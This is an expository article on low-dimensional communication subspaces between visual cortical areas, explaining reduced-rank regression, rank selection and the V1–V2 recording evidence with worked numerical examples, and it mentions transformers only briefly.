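# Low-dimensional communication subspaces between cortical areas, and their counterpart in transformers

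## Population activity, subspaces and the wiring between cortical areas

A communication subspace is a small set of activity patterns in one brain area that predict activity in another. The term comes from research on the visual cortex of monkeys. Semedo (2018), in *Inter-area communication in the brain*, analysed simultaneous recordings from two connected visual areas and found that fluctuations in the second area correlated with only a few of the patterns of fluctuation in the first. The remaining patterns are private with respect to the second area, meaning that activity can change along them without changing the prediction.

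Transformers, the artificial neural networks behind large language models, have a related arrangement. Their components exchange information through a shared vector, a long list of numbers that every component can read from and add to, but each component uses only some of the vector's directions. The same linear algebra describes both cases and can be explained with very small numbers.

### Activity space

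Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which researchers usually count in short windows of time, such as a tenth of a second. If three neurons fire 5, 2 and 8 spikes in one window, the list (5, 2, 8) marks a point in the population's activity space, which has one axis for each neuron. A hundred neurons need a hundred axes, but the arithmetic stays the same. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, call the list of activities at one moment the population state. As time passes, the state traces a path through the space.

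In this literature, a dimension is a direction in activity space, or a weighted pattern across neurons. With three neurons, the direction (1, 0, 0) means the first neuron changes alone. The direction (1, 1, 0) means the first two rise together, and (1, −1, 0) means the first rises while the second falls by the same amount. Three neurons allow at most three independent directions, but there are infinitely many ways to choose them, and most involve directions that combine several neurons. A subspace is the set of all weighted combinations of a few chosen directions, so one direction gives a line and two independent directions give a plane. A communication subspace is flat, whereas Bayones and colleagues reserve the word "manifold" for the set of states that a circuit actually occupies, which may be curved.

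Projection measures how far a state extends along a direction. To calculate it, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results. For the state (5, 2, 8) and the direction (1, 1, 0), the sum is 5 + 2 + 0 = 7, which is the position along that direction up to a scale factor. Two directions are orthogonal, or at right angles, if the same calculation on them gives zero. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) are orthogonal because 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so a change along one does not change the position along the other.

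Covariance measures how neurons vary together. For example, over four repeats of the same stimulus, one neuron's spike counts might differ from its average by 2, 1, −1 and −2, and a second neuron's by 1, 2, −2 and −1. Their covariance is the average of the products of these paired differences, which is 2. Each neuron's variance, its covariance with itself, is 2.5. A covariance matrix lists these numbers in a table with one row and one column per neuron, and the variance along any direction can be calculated from it. In this example, the variance is 4.5 along the direction in which both neurons rise together, which is the population's dominant dimension, and 0.5 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls.

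Principal component analysis finds such directions and ranks them by variance. Factor analysis, a related method, counts only the variance that neurons share. Wu and Pillow (2025) point out in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication* that a few principal components hold much of the total variability in many large recordings. These components describe only one population, and which of its dimensions are relevant to a second population depends on the map between the two.

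### Three source neurons and two target neurons

Let three source neurons, with activities x1, x2 and x3, drive two target neurons according to

y1 = x1 + x2

y2 = 2x1 + 2x2

The third source neuron has no connection to either target. A weighted sum only approximates what real neurons do, since they have thresholds and delays, but the idea of a communication subspace relies on this approximation. The table starts with every source neuron firing 5 spikes and changes that state in three ways.

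| Source activity (x1, x2, x3) | Change from the starting state | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 5) | none | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 5) | (1, 1, 0) | 12 | 24 |
| (6, 4, 5) | (1, −1, 0) | 10 | 20 |
| (5, 5, 6) | (0, 0, 1) | 10 | 20 |

Both targets depend only on x1 + x2, so the map passes on one independent dimension and has rank 1. Wu and Pillow write a low-rank map as two steps. In the example, the first step projects the three source activities onto (1, 1, 0) to get one number, and the second multiplies that number by 1 and 2 to get y1 and y2. Therefore y2 is always twice y1, and this source can never change the two target neurons independently of each other.

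The null space of a map is the set of changes in source activity that leave the activity of every target neuron unchanged. Here it is the plane spanned by (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so a large change that combines the two, such as (3, −3, 7), also has no effect. The rank and the dimension of the null space add up to the number of source neurons, here 1 + 2 = 3.

The two null patterns have different causes. The pattern (0, 0, 1) has no effect on the targets because the third neuron has no connection to them. The pattern (1, −1, 0) involves two neurons that both project to both targets. Raising the rate of either one alone would make both targets respond, and their effects cancel only when one rises and the other falls by the same amount. A dimension without effect on a target therefore need not be a separate set of neurons, and a diagram of which cells project where would not reveal one like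 (1, −1, 0). Byron Yu of Carnegie Mellon University, one of Semedo's supervisors, made the same point in the Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another*. He said that a communication subspace can exist whether or not all the neurons project between the areas, because what matters is "how the weights of the connections are configured".

The pattern (1, −1, 0) cancels only if every target neuron gives x1 and x2 equal weight. If the second target were y2 = 2x1 + x2, the pattern would raise it by 1. The weight matrix would then have rank 2, and only multiples of (0, 0, 1) would remain in the null space. With many target neurons and unrelated weights, almost any change in the connected source neurons would change the activity of at least one target.

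Some null space is unavoidable in practice, so finding one means little. The rank of a linear map cannot exceed the number of target neurons. Semedo's recordings had on average about 113 neurons in the source area and 29 in the target area, so under any linear map, more than 80 source dimensions have no bearing on the recorded target neurons. The empirical question is whether the rank is well below the number of target neurons, and also lower than the dimensionality of the target's own activity would suggest.

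### The visual areas and their connections

Most of the experiments were done in the visual cortex. Signals from the eyes reach the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the head, through a relay in the thalamus called the lateral geniculate nucleus. *The Circuitry of V1 and V2* (Sincich and Horton, 2005) describes V1 and the neighbouring secondary area, V2, as the foundation of the cortical visual system. V4, which is further along, receives input from V2 and other areas and sends signals on towards the temporal lobe regions that support object recognition. Connections leading away from the eyes, such as those from V1 to V2 and from V2 to V4, are called feedforward, and those in the opposite direction are called feedback.

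Semedo chose V1 and V2 because they are the two largest visual areas of the macaque and are densely connected in both directions. The recordings came from the layers of V1 that send output to V2 and from the middle layers of V2, where that output mainly arrives. The neurons in the two areas also had overlapping receptive fields, so they responded to the same part of the visual scene. This makes it more likely that the recorded populations interact directly, but does not prove that any particular pair of neurons does.

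The tracing study *A direct interareal feedback-to-feedforward circuit in primate visual cortex* reports that V1 neurons projecting to V2 receive direct synapses from V2 neurons, but none from the other higher visual areas that project to V1. These direct feedback inputs are a tiny fraction of the long-range cortical input to the V1 cells, most of which comes from within V1. A recording of V1 therefore picks up a lot of activity generated within V1 and some that originates in V2. The terms "source" and "target" thus label the predicting and predicted populations and don't imply a causal direction. Wu and Pillow note that no region is purely an input or an output, and that an analyst can swap the labels and run the regression the other way.

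Most of the possible connections between cortical areas exist. Markov and colleagues injected 29 areas of the macaque cortex with tracers, which travel back along axons and label the cells that project into the injected area. *Connection strength of the macaque connectome augments topological and functional network attributes* reports that the resulting dataset contains 1,615 pathways between areas. According to *Delayed correlations improve the reconstruction of the brain connectome*, about 66 per cent of the possible directed connections among the 29 injected areas exist.

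One area projects to many others, but species differ in how many areas a single neuron reaches. In mice, most V1 neurons project to more than one area, and *Projections of the Mouse Primary Visual Cortex* describes four combinations of target areas that single neurons project to more often than expected by chance. In monkeys, a neuron with a feedforward projection sends it almost exclusively to one higher area. Separate groups of cells could therefore do part of the work of sending different signals to different areas in monkeys, but they could not do all of it in mice. In both species, something else would have to determine which activity patterns in the cells projecting to an area affect that area.

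### Trial-to-trial fluctuations

A neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next. If a neuron fires 10 spikes on average to a striped pattern and 13 on one showing, its fluctuation on that trial is +3. *Visual information is broadcast among cortical areas in discrete channels* isolates these fluctuations in the usual way, by subtracting a neuron's mean response to each of 72 moving gratings from its spike count on every trial with that grating.

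Some of this variability may be noise within the cell, such as chance in the release of transmitter at a synapse, and some may reflect input from unrecorded neurons (*Variance in population firing rate as a measure of slow time-scale correlation* raises both possibilities). Neurons tend to share variability, so when one fires above its average, others are likely to do so too. This sharing matters because variability that arose independently in each cell would be useless for relating two areas. The standard measure, given in *Understanding Sensory Information Processing Through Simultaneous Multi-area Population Recordings*, is the correlation between two neurons' spike counts over repeats of one stimulus. It is usually called "noise correlation" because the shared part is considered unrelated to the stimulus.

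One reason researchers work with these leftovers rather than with average responses is that two neurons that both prefer vertical stripes will have similar average responses across a set of images even if no path connects them. Holding the image fixed removes that similarity. Researchers can then test whether a V2 neuron fires more than usual on the same trials in which a certain pattern in V1 is stronger than usual. Semedo checked that the relation depended on this trial-by-trial match by shuffling the trials, so that V1 activity from one trial was paired with V2 activity from another. After the shuffle, V1 activity no longer predicted V2 activity at all.

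The other reason is that V2 very probably transforms its input nonlinearly, so a weighted sum would describe the full range of responses badly. It would describe small departures from one fixed response better, because a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. Semedo therefore treated the response to each grating as a fixed point and analysed the small fluctuations around it separately.

A limitation of this method is that the rest of the brain can still vary while the stimulus is held constant. A change in overall excitability, or input from a third area, can make V1 and V2 fluctuate together without any signal passing between them.

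### How activity could reach one area and not another

V1 connects to many areas, and large numbers of its neurons contribute to each pathway. This makes it hard to explain how some of V1's activity can affect a given target area while the rest has no effect there. The wiring also changes far too slowly to be rebuilt each time an animal shifts its attention from an object's colour to its movement, so something other than anatomy must adjust the flow of signals between areas.

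One proposal relies on firing rates, since a population that fires more drives its targets harder. This surely happens, but by itself it amplifies everything the population carries, for every area that receives it. A second proposal relies on timing. Under the communication-through-coherence hypothesis, which *Brain rhythms in cognition* (2025) credits to Pascal Fries, rhythmic activity makes an area more excitable at some moments than at others, and spikes that arrive at the more excitable moments are more likely to trigger further spikes. Two areas would communicate well when they oscillate at the same frequency with a lag that matches the travel time between them, and a shift in frequency or lag would stop them communicating.

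Researchers have often observed stronger synchrony between areas during attention and memory tasks, but they dispute whether synchrony enables communication or results from it. *Principles of large-scale neural interactions* (Vinck, Uran and colleagues, 2023) lists the second account, coherence through communication, among four candidate mechanisms. In this account, ordinary transmission of a signal from one area to another would itself make their rhythms agree. A model by Schneider and colleagues, discussed in *Brain rhythms in cognition*, derives coherence from the sender's connections and rhythms, without requiring the receiver to oscillate in step.

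A third proposal, the communication subspace, is that the pattern of activity across source neurons determines which areas a signal affects. If we add to the earlier example a neuron in another area with activity z = x1 − x2, the pattern (1, 1, 0) changes y1 and y2 but not z, while (1, −1, 0) changes only z. The source neurons x1 and x2 project to both areas in each case. Semedo simulated two target areas that each depended on activity in a different plane of a three-neuron source's activity space. A fluctuation perpendicular to one plane affected only the other area. When both targets depended on the whole space, every fluctuation affected both.

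Semedo considers the scheme to have an advantage over coherence because it doesn't need coordinated oscillations, though it doesn't rule them out. According to *Distributed and dynamical communication*, the circuit mechanisms that create and rapidly reconfigure such subspaces remain unclear. Adam Kohn, whose laboratory made the V1 and V2 recordings, suggested to the Simons Foundation that the brain might adjust how strongly two regions are coupled by producing more or less of the activity that lies in the subspace. The source neurons would fire in a different combination, and the synapses could stay the same.

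## What a communication subspace is and how it is estimated

Researchers locate the subspace in a recording by fitting a regression that predicts the activity of the target neurons from that of the source neurons, with a cap on the rank of its weight matrix. They have to do this before they can measure how much of V1's activity lies in the subspace. The same regression also formally defines the subspace.

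### The definition

Suppose a recording contains m source neurons and n target neurons. The source activity fills a matrix X, with one row per time bin and one column per neuron, and the target activity fills a matrix Y with the same rows. The model is

Y = XW + E

Here W is an m × n matrix of weights, and E is noise, meaning whatever part of the target activity the weighted sums leave over. W has rank r if it is the product of two thinner matrices,

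W = UVᵀ

where U has m rows, V has n rows, and both have r linearly independent columns. The raised T stands for the transpose, a matrix with its rows and columns swapped. Communication is low-dimensional if r is smaller than both m and n.

The columns of U span the communication subspace, and each column is a predictive dimension. A source dimension is private if it is orthogonal to all of them. The columns of V are patterns across the target neurons, and source activity can predict target activity only along combinations of these patterns. In the earlier example with three source neurons and two target neurons, U is the single column (1, 1, 0) and V is the single column (1, 2). The target pattern (2, −1) is orthogonal to V, so the model treats any activity along it as noise, whatever its cause.

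The individual columns of U have no meaning of their own, because different pairs of U and V give the same W. For example, doubling U and halving V leaves W unchanged. A matching change in V can also offset any invertible mixing of the columns of U. Two analysts can therefore report different predictive dimensions and still agree on the subspace these dimensions span.

Activity along a private dimension can still correlate with the target. In the example, if the unconnected third source neuron tends to fire when the first one does, its spike counts will rise and fall with those of the target neurons. A regression can distinguish the two source neurons because it fits the weights for all the source neurons jointly, and x3 adds nothing to the prediction once x1 is accounted for. This works only if x1 and x3 sometimes vary separately, because otherwise no regression could determine which of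 them should get the weight.

### Reduced-rank regression in three steps

The standard estimator is reduced-rank regression, which finds the W of rank r with the smallest squared prediction error. Wu and Pillow describe it in three steps.

The first step is an ordinary least-squares fit with no limit on the rank:

W_LS = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

XᵀY measures how each source neuron varies with each target neuron, and (XᵀX)⁻¹ corrects for correlations among the source neurons. Least squares fits each target neuron separately, giving it its own column of weights, which is a direction in the source's activity space. Noise in the data shifts each direction slightly and differently, so the directions almost never lie exactly in a common lower-dimensional subspace, even if the true weights do. A plain least-squares fit would therefore suggest full-rank communication in nearly every recording.

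In the second step, the analyst applies principal component analysis to the predicted target activity, XW_LS. The top r components, which form the columns of a matrix V_r, are the target patterns along which the prediction varies most. They can differ from the dominant dimensions of the target's recorded activity, because much of that activity may be unrelated to the source.

The third step projects the least-squares weights onto those r patterns:

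W_RRR = W_LS V_r V_rᵀ

The predictive dimensions are the columns of W_LS V_r. Semedo notes that these columns are generally not orthogonal, although the activity along them is uncorrelated.

No other matrix of rank r predicts the training data better. The errors of the least-squares fit are orthogonal to every weighted sum of the source neurons' activity, so the squared error of any low-rank prediction equals the squared error of the least-squares prediction plus the squared distance between the two predictions. The first term is the same for every candidate, so the best matrix is the one that minimises the second. Its prediction is the best rank-r approximation to the least-squares prediction, which is given by the top r principal components of the least-squares prediction.

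Reduced-rank regression still gives the best linear prediction of the chosen rank when the noise isn't Gaussian, as with integer spike counts, or when the target transforms its input nonlinearly. In these cases, however, its weights no longer describe the true transformation.

### Why large weights can lose to small ones

Reduced-rank regression usually gives a different result from the simpler method of fitting W_LS and then taking the best low-rank approximation of the weights. The simpler method uses singular value decomposition to split W_LS into independent components ordered by strength, and keeps the strongest r. The results differ because a weight's effect on the target depends on how much the source varies along the dimension the weight applies to.

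Wu and Pillow illustrate the difference with two source dimensions whose weights are 2 and 1 and whose variances are 1 and 9. In the simplest version, each dimension is a single neuron that drives one target neuron without noise:

y1 = 2x1, where x1 has variance 1

y2 = x2, where x2 has variance 9

The variance that reaches the target is the source variance multiplied by the square of the weight, which is 1 × 4 = 4 for the first pair and 9 × 1 = 9 for the second. If only one dimension can be kept, reduced-rank regression keeps the second, despite its weaker weight, and preserves 9 of the 13 units of communicated variance. Truncating the weight matrix keeps the first and preserves only 4. The truncated matrix is still the better approximation to the weights, with a squared error of 1 compared with 4 for reduced-rank regression.

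Truncation also depends on the units of measurement. If we record x2 in units three times as large, its variance falls from 9 to 1 and its weight rises from 1 to 3. The neurons behave as before, but truncation now keeps the second pair. Reduced-rank regression makes the same prediction in either unit, because the changes in the neuron's weight and variance cancel. The two methods are guaranteed to agree only when the source varies equally in all directions. Cortical populations are far from this, since neurons share much of their variability.

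### Two related methods

Principal components regression also predicts the target from a few source dimensions, but it chooses them without using the target activity. It takes the r dominant dimensions of the source and regresses the target activity on the activity along them by least squares. If those dimensions are private, the method discards the predictive ones before the regression.

Canonical correlation analysis treats the two areas symmetrically. It finds the pair of activity patterns, one in each area, that correlate most strongly, then a second pair, and so on. It doesn't take into account how much variance the patterns explain, so it can find a pair that correlates almost perfectly but explains very little of the target area's activity. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (Kong, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists both canonical correlation analysis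 and reduced-rank regression as ways of analysing communication subspaces, the first aimed at maximal correlation and the second at predictive accuracy.

In symbols, with ‖·‖² for the sum of the squares of all entries in a matrix, the objectives are:

| Method | Objective |
|---|---|
| Reduced-rank regression | Minimise ‖Y − XUVᵀ‖² over U and V |
| Truncating the weights | Minimise ‖W_LS − UVᵀ‖² over U and V |
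| Principal components regression | Minimise ‖Y − XU_PCAVᵀ‖² over V, with U_PCA set to the source's top components |
| Canonical correlation analysis | Maximise the correlation between Xu and Yv over the patterns u and v |

The four methods can each give a different answer for the same populations. To see this, we can add two more pairs of neurons to the example and some noise to each target neuron. Each source neuron again drives only its own target neuron, and the source neurons vary independently of each other.

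| Source neuron | Source variance | Weight | Communicated variance | Noise variance in the target neuron | Correlation within the pair | Method that keeps this pair at rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 0.50 | Truncating the weights |
| x2 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 16 | 0.60 | Reduced-rank regression |
| x3 | 16 | 0.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.50 | Principal components regression |
| x4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | Canonical correlation analysis |

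These answers are all valid because each method measures something different. Reduced-rank regression measures how much of the target's activity a few source dimensions can predict. It favours target neurons with large variance, because their errors dominate the sum of squared errors. Semedo describes canonical correlation analysis as a symmetric version of reduced-rank regression that equalises the variance of both populations rather than only the source. The two methods find the same dimensions if the target's activity has equal variance in all directions.

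Wu and Pillow also describe a version of reduced-rank regression for target neurons whose noise is unequal or correlated. It alternates between estimating the weights and the noise covariance, and gives less influence to errors along noisy directions. In simulations with one very noisy target dimension, it recovered the true weights much better than the standard method. On a V1–V2 recording, it improved prediction only slightly, and only for ranks above 3.

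### Choosing the rank

In reduced-rank regression, the analyst has to choose the rank. Training error can't guide the choice because it never rises with the rank, since a matrix of rank 3 can reproduce anything that a matrix of rank 2 can. Researchers therefore test each rank on held-out data. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the recording into ten parts, fit the weights on nine, predict the tenth, and repeat until each part has been predicted once.

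The usual score is R², which *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics* defines as one minus the ratio of the squared prediction error to the target's squared deviation from its mean. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. On new data, a model can do worse than guessing the mean and score below 0.

As the rank increases, the held-out score rises while the added dimensions carry enough signal, then falls slowly as further dimensions mostly fit noise in the training data. One option is to choose the rank with the highest score. Semedo instead chose the smallest rank whose average score was within one standard error of the highest. The standard error measures how uncertain the average over the ten parts is. Suppose ranks 1 to 4 score 0.100, 0.118, 0.121 and 0.122, with a standard error of 0.005. The peak is at rank 4, but the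 one-standard-error rule selects rank 2, the smallest rank that scores at least 0.122 − 0.005 = 0.117. The selected rank varies less when the data are split differently, because the exact position of a flat peak depends largely on chance. The rule also leaves out weak dimensions by design, so its dimension counts tend to be low.

The estimated rank depends heavily on the amount of data. Semedo et al. had 400 trials for each stimulus. When they repeated the analysis with 100, they could identify only one predictive dimension on average, both for V2 and for a held-out group of V1 neurons used for comparison. Both counts were still increasing at 400. The estimated rank is therefore the number of dimensions that a given recording can support, which may be well below the number through which the areas interact. It probably also depends on the number of recorded neurons. Comparisons between two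 targets are safer than absolute counts, provided that both analyses use the same amount of data and similar populations.

The estimated dimensionality of the subspace also depends on the estimator. Wu and Pillow reanalysed one session from Semedo's V1–V2 recordings, with 111 source neurons in V1 and 37 target neurons in V2. An unrestricted weight matrix has 111 × 37 = 4,107 entries. A rank of 4 reduces the number of free parameters to 576, which is still a lot to estimate from noisy spike counts. Wu and Pillow compared standard reduced-rank regression with a version that has a ridge penalty, which adds to the prediction error a term proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The standard method predicted held-out V2 activity best at rank 4. With the penalty, prediction kept improving up to rank 7 and was better than without it at every rank from 1 to 10.

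The penalty changes only the first of the three steps. The least-squares weights give way to

W_ridge = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the source neurons are uncorrelated, each weight shrinks by the factor s/(s + λ), where s is the sum of that neuron's squared activity over all time bins. For example, with 4,000 time bins and λ = 5,000, the value that Wu and Pillow selected, a neuron with variance 9 keeps 88 per cent of its weight and a neuron with variance 1 keeps 44 per cent. The penalty thus acts most strongly on source dimensions with little variance, where the data constrain the weights least. This reduces overfitting, but it also tilts the fitted subspace towards the source's dominant dimensions, which is worth remembering when a study goes on to ask whether the two coincide.

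The difference between 4 and 7 shows that one session determines the rank only loosely. Wu and Pillow chose λ by the same test error they used to compare the methods, which may make the penalised fit look slightly better than it is. Semedo avoided this in his full-rank ridge fits by choosing the penalty within the training data. Both 4 and 7 are peak ranks, whereas Semedo's average of 2.2 dimensions for V2 comes from the one-standard-error rule, so they are not comparable.

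A ridge penalty is now common in this work. *Vulnerability of short-term memory in a mouse model of Alzheimer’s disease* builds its low-rank matrix from ridge weights, and *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* also starts from a ridge fit. The penalty is especially useful when many neurons are nearly silent. A silent neuron's weight has no effect on the prediction, so an unpenalised fit can set it arbitrarily, and the error appears only when the neuron becomes active. Semedo simulated this case, keeping the map between the areas fixed. Subspaces fitted to the sparse activity between stimuli predicted poorly during stimulation, and a ridge penalty removed much of the discrepancy.

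Nonlinear responses and spiking noise could also distort the estimated rank. To test this, Semedo simulated target activity by applying weights of known rank to recorded V1 activity, then drew random spike counts around it. The estimated number of dimensions closely matched the true number, particularly when it was small. This was also true when he squared the weighted sums before drawing the spike counts. The test covered only linear and squared transformations, and the method would miss a nonlinear relation that leaves no linear correlation between source and target.

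### Effective dimensionality, alignment and strength

Rank counts every dimension equally, however little it contributes. Wu and Pillow therefore suggest reporting the participation ratio of the predicted activity as well. If the variances of the prediction along its principal components are λ1, λ2 and so on, the ratio is

PR = (λ1 + λ2 + …)² / (λ1² + λ2² + …)

The participation ratio equals 1 if all the predicted variance lies in one dimension, and r if the variance is equal in all r dimensions. For communicated variances of 4 and 9, it is 13²/(16 + 81) = 1.74. It is most informative for models of high rank. For example, if a rank-10 fit has 95 per cent of its variance split evenly between two dimensions and the rest spread over the other eight, the participation ratio is about 2.2.

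The effective number of shared dimensions extends the participation ratio to two datasets without fitting a regression. Giaffar, Rullán Buxó and Aoi (2024), in *The Effective Number of Shared Dimensions Between Paired Datasets*, compute it from the variances of the two datasets and the overlap between their principal axes. In one artificial example, two datasets shared ten dimensions, but the variance fell steeply from one dimension to the next. Canonical correlation analysis gave ten, and the new measure gave 3.4. They also simulated recordings with five shared dimensions, varying the number of samples and the fraction of missing activity. Their measure changed less than canonical correlation analysis or reduced-rank regression did, but it was consistently below five. It is a stable summary for small datasets, though it doesn't identify which source patterns predict the target.

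Alignment is a separate matter from the number of dimensions. A communication subspace might contain the source's dominant dimensions, in which case the target follows most of what the source does, or it might consist of directions in which the source hardly varies. Wu and Pillow's input alignment index places a fitted map between these extremes. It starts from the total communicated variance, which is 4 + 9 = 13 in the example with weights 2 and 1. The next step is to ask how large and how small this total could become if we rotated the weights relative to the source activity without changing their strengths. The maximum pairs the stronger weight with the larger variance and is 4 × 9 + 1 × 1 = 37. The minimum pairs it with the smaller variance and is 4 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 13. The index is

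(actual − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

which here is (13 − 13)/(37 − 13) = 0. If the same weights applied to directions halfway between the two axes, the source variance along each would be 5, the communicated variance would be 25, and the index would be 0.5. A value near 1 means that the strongest weights apply to the dominant dimensions, so that principal components regression would find much the same subspace. A value of 0 doesn't by itself mean that the dominant dimension is private. In the example, the dominant dimension has the weaker of the two weights and still supplies 9 of the 13 units.

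The third measure, the communication fraction, concerns strength. It divides the communicated variance by the total variance of the target population:

CF = communicated variance / total target variance

The larger table gives noise variances of 12 and 16 for the first two pairs, so the total variance of their target neurons is 16 + 25 = 41, and the communication fraction is 13/41, or about 0.32. This fraction separates weak links from strong ones of equal rank, since two dimensions could account for most of the target's activity or almost none of it. Wu and Pillow define a similar alignment index for the target side, which compares the communicated variance along each of the target's principal components with the total variance along that component. In the two-pair example, the index is 0.69 because most of the communicated variance goes to y2, the target neuron that varies more.

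A low communication fraction does not necessarily mean a weak connection, because an electrode array misses most of the neurons that project to the target. Semedo simulated target neurons that were exact weighted sums of a large source population, without noise. Observing 100 of 500 source neurons gave an R² of 0.28, and observing 100 of 5,000 gave 0.11. Correlations within the source also affect the score. *Emergence of cortical network motifs for short-term memory during learning* reports that prediction improved when neurons were more correlated, and that these correlations fell as the mice learned their task. To compare early and late stages fairly, the study matched the correlations, then drew 20 neurons from each region at random and averaged over 20 such draws.

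### Preparing the recordings

Before running a regression, an analyst chooses how long each time bin should be. Long bins give more reliable counts, but they blur fast changes and leave fewer rows of data. Wu and Pillow recommend the longest bin that is no longer than the fluctuations of interest. Semedo used 100-millisecond bins over one second of each response, so 400 trials gave 4,000 rows, whereas one-second bins would have given 400. Prediction improved with longer bins, but the estimated number of dimensions became less reliable because there was less data. *Distributed and dynamical communication* uses 20-millisecond bins on a simulated circuit, which can generate as much data as the analysis requires.

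Signals also take time to travel between areas, so the analyst can pair each source bin with a slightly later target bin. The delay can be the one at which the two areas correlate best, or the analyst can fit the regression at a range of delays and keep the one that predicts best. With bins of 100 milliseconds and no delay, a single bin can contain both the signal from V1 to V2 and the signal back. For this reason, *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* uses the name "additive interaction subspace" instead of "communication subspace" for what it finds without a delay, although the formula is the same.

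Some newer models estimate delays instead of setting them in advance. Kong and colleagues describe one called DLAG, which separates activity shared across areas from activity within each area and estimates a delay for the shared part. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* proposes applying reduced-rank regression separately to each frequency of the activity. This could test the theory's prediction that the V1–V2 subspace has the fewest dimensions at the frequency where the two areas are most coherent.

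The choice of which mean to subtract determines which kind of variation the regression explains. The simplest choice is each neuron's overall average, which leaves in any rise and fall that the stimulus causes on every trial. If both areas respond strongly at first and then settle down, this shared time course will improve the prediction. Semedo removed it by subtracting a separate average for every time bin after stimulus onset. Wu and Pillow consider this appropriate if stimulus information reaches the target without passing through the source. If the source does relay that information, the subtraction removes part of the signal whose transmission is being studied. But leaving the mean in can raise the estimated rank by one.

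The same problem arises when a circuit switches between states. The model in *Distributed and dynamical communication* alternates between active and quiet periods, called On and Off states, and the analysis subtracts a separate average for each. If it subtracted a single average instead, every switch would appear as a large fluctuation common to both areas, and that fluctuation could easily become the first predictive dimension.

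Neurons with high firing rates raise a similar concern, because their larger fluctuations have more influence on the fit. Semedo repeated his analysis after scaling every neuron's activity to the same variance and found similar results. He also left out neurons that fired fewer than 0.5 spikes per second on average.

The last decision is whether to fit all stimuli together or separately. Semedo fitted each of the eight gratings separately, which gave eight weight matrices per session. Separate fits allow the map to differ between stimuli, as it would need to if V2 is nonlinear. But each fit uses only an eighth of the data, which makes weak dimensions harder to detect. Also, even if each grating needs only a few dimensions, all eight together may need more.

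## Evidence that visual areas interact through few dimensions

The evidence for a communication subspace between V1 and V2 comes mainly from five recording sessions in three macaques. Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues published the analysis in *Cortical areas interact through a communication subspace* (*Neuron*, 2019). Semedo's 2018 thesis covers the same recordings at greater length and gives the detailed numbers. The main result is that it takes fewer dimensions of V1 activity to predict V2 neurons than to predict other V1 neurons.

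### The recordings and the held-out V1 neurons

The monkeys were under sufentanil, an opioid anaesthetic, and a muscle relaxant kept their eyes still. A grid of 96 electrodes recorded spikes in the output layers of V1. The researchers lowered a second, movable set of electrodes through V1 and the white matter beneath it into the middle layers of V2. In each session they recorded 88 to 159 neurons in V1 and 24 to 37 in V2. These counts include some small clusters of cells whose spikes they could not tell apart.

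The animals viewed striped gratings that drifted across a screen at eight orientations. Each grating appeared 400 times, for 1.28 seconds each time, after a 1.5-second pause. Semedo counted each neuron's spikes in 100-millisecond bins over one second, starting 160 milliseconds after the grating appeared, and subtracted from each count the neuron's mean count for that grating and bin. Eight gratings in each of five sessions gave 40 data sets.

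The estimated rank depends on the number of trials, so a low rank in these data would be weak evidence by itself. Semedo therefore applied the same method within V1 for comparison. For each data set, he set aside some V1 neurons as a second target and used the remaining 64 to 135 to predict both targets.

The held-out V1 group had the same number of neurons as the V2 group and the same distribution of firing rates. Semedo sorted both populations into intervals by firing rate and, within each interval, took the same number of neurons from each area, equal to the smaller of the two counts. If an interval contained 12 V1 neurons and 5 V2 neurons, for example, he drew 5 at random from V1 and kept all 5 from V2. The matched groups had 22 neurons on average. He repeated the draw 25 times and averaged the results so that they didn't depend on which V1 neurons he drew. The two predictions therefore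 differed mainly in the area the target neurons came from, since the source, target size and firing rates were the same.

### Fewer dimensions for V2 than for V1

V2 and the held-out V1 group were about equally predictable from the V1 source population. The average correlation between a V1 neuron and a V2 neuron was 0.07, the same as between two V1 neurons. A single source neuron predicted just over 1 per cent of a target neuron's variability in either area. The whole source population predicted 15.2 per cent of the variability in V2 and 12.9 per cent in the held-out V1 group. This difference was significant across the 40 data sets but not across the five sessions. Since the source population predicted V2 at least as well as it predicted the held-out V1 group, a weaker link between the areas cannot explain a lower rank for the interaction between V1 and V2.

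About 85 per cent of V2's variability remained unpredicted. Much of it could be unpredictable randomness in the target neurons' spiking. Semedo simulated target neurons whose firing rates were a fixed linear function of the recorded V1 activity, with random spiking around those rates. For the held-out V1 group, predictions of the real neurons were 95 per cent as accurate as predictions of the simulated ones. For V2, they were 70 per cent as accurate. The larger shortfall in V2 could reflect nonlinear processing or input from unrecorded cells.

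Reduced-rank regression needed an average of 2.2 dimensions to predict V2 and 3.5 to predict the held-out V1 neurons. In one representative data set, it needed two and six. Limiting the rank barely reduced accuracy. The low-rank models predicted 15.0 per cent of V2's variability and 12.3 per cent of V1's, compared with 15.2 and 12.9 per cent for regressions without a limit.

The difference of 1.3 dimensions is modest, but it is probably an underestimate, because it grew as Semedo increased the number of trials from 100 to 400. It also appeared at every bin width he tried, from 20 milliseconds to one second, though less clearly with wide bins.

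The main tests treat the 40 data sets as independent, although each of the five sessions contributed eight of them. Semedo repeated the tests on the five session averages, and the difference in dimensions remained significant. But the five sessions came from only three monkeys, so the recordings can't show how much the result varies between animals.

### Whether simpler activity in V2 explains the difference

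A lower rank for V2 could arise just because V2 activity is simpler. If all the recorded V2 neurons rose and fell together, for example, a single source dimension would be enough to predict them, however rich the connections between the areas. To test this, Semedo used factor analysis to count the dimensions needed to capture 95 per cent of the shared variance in each target population.

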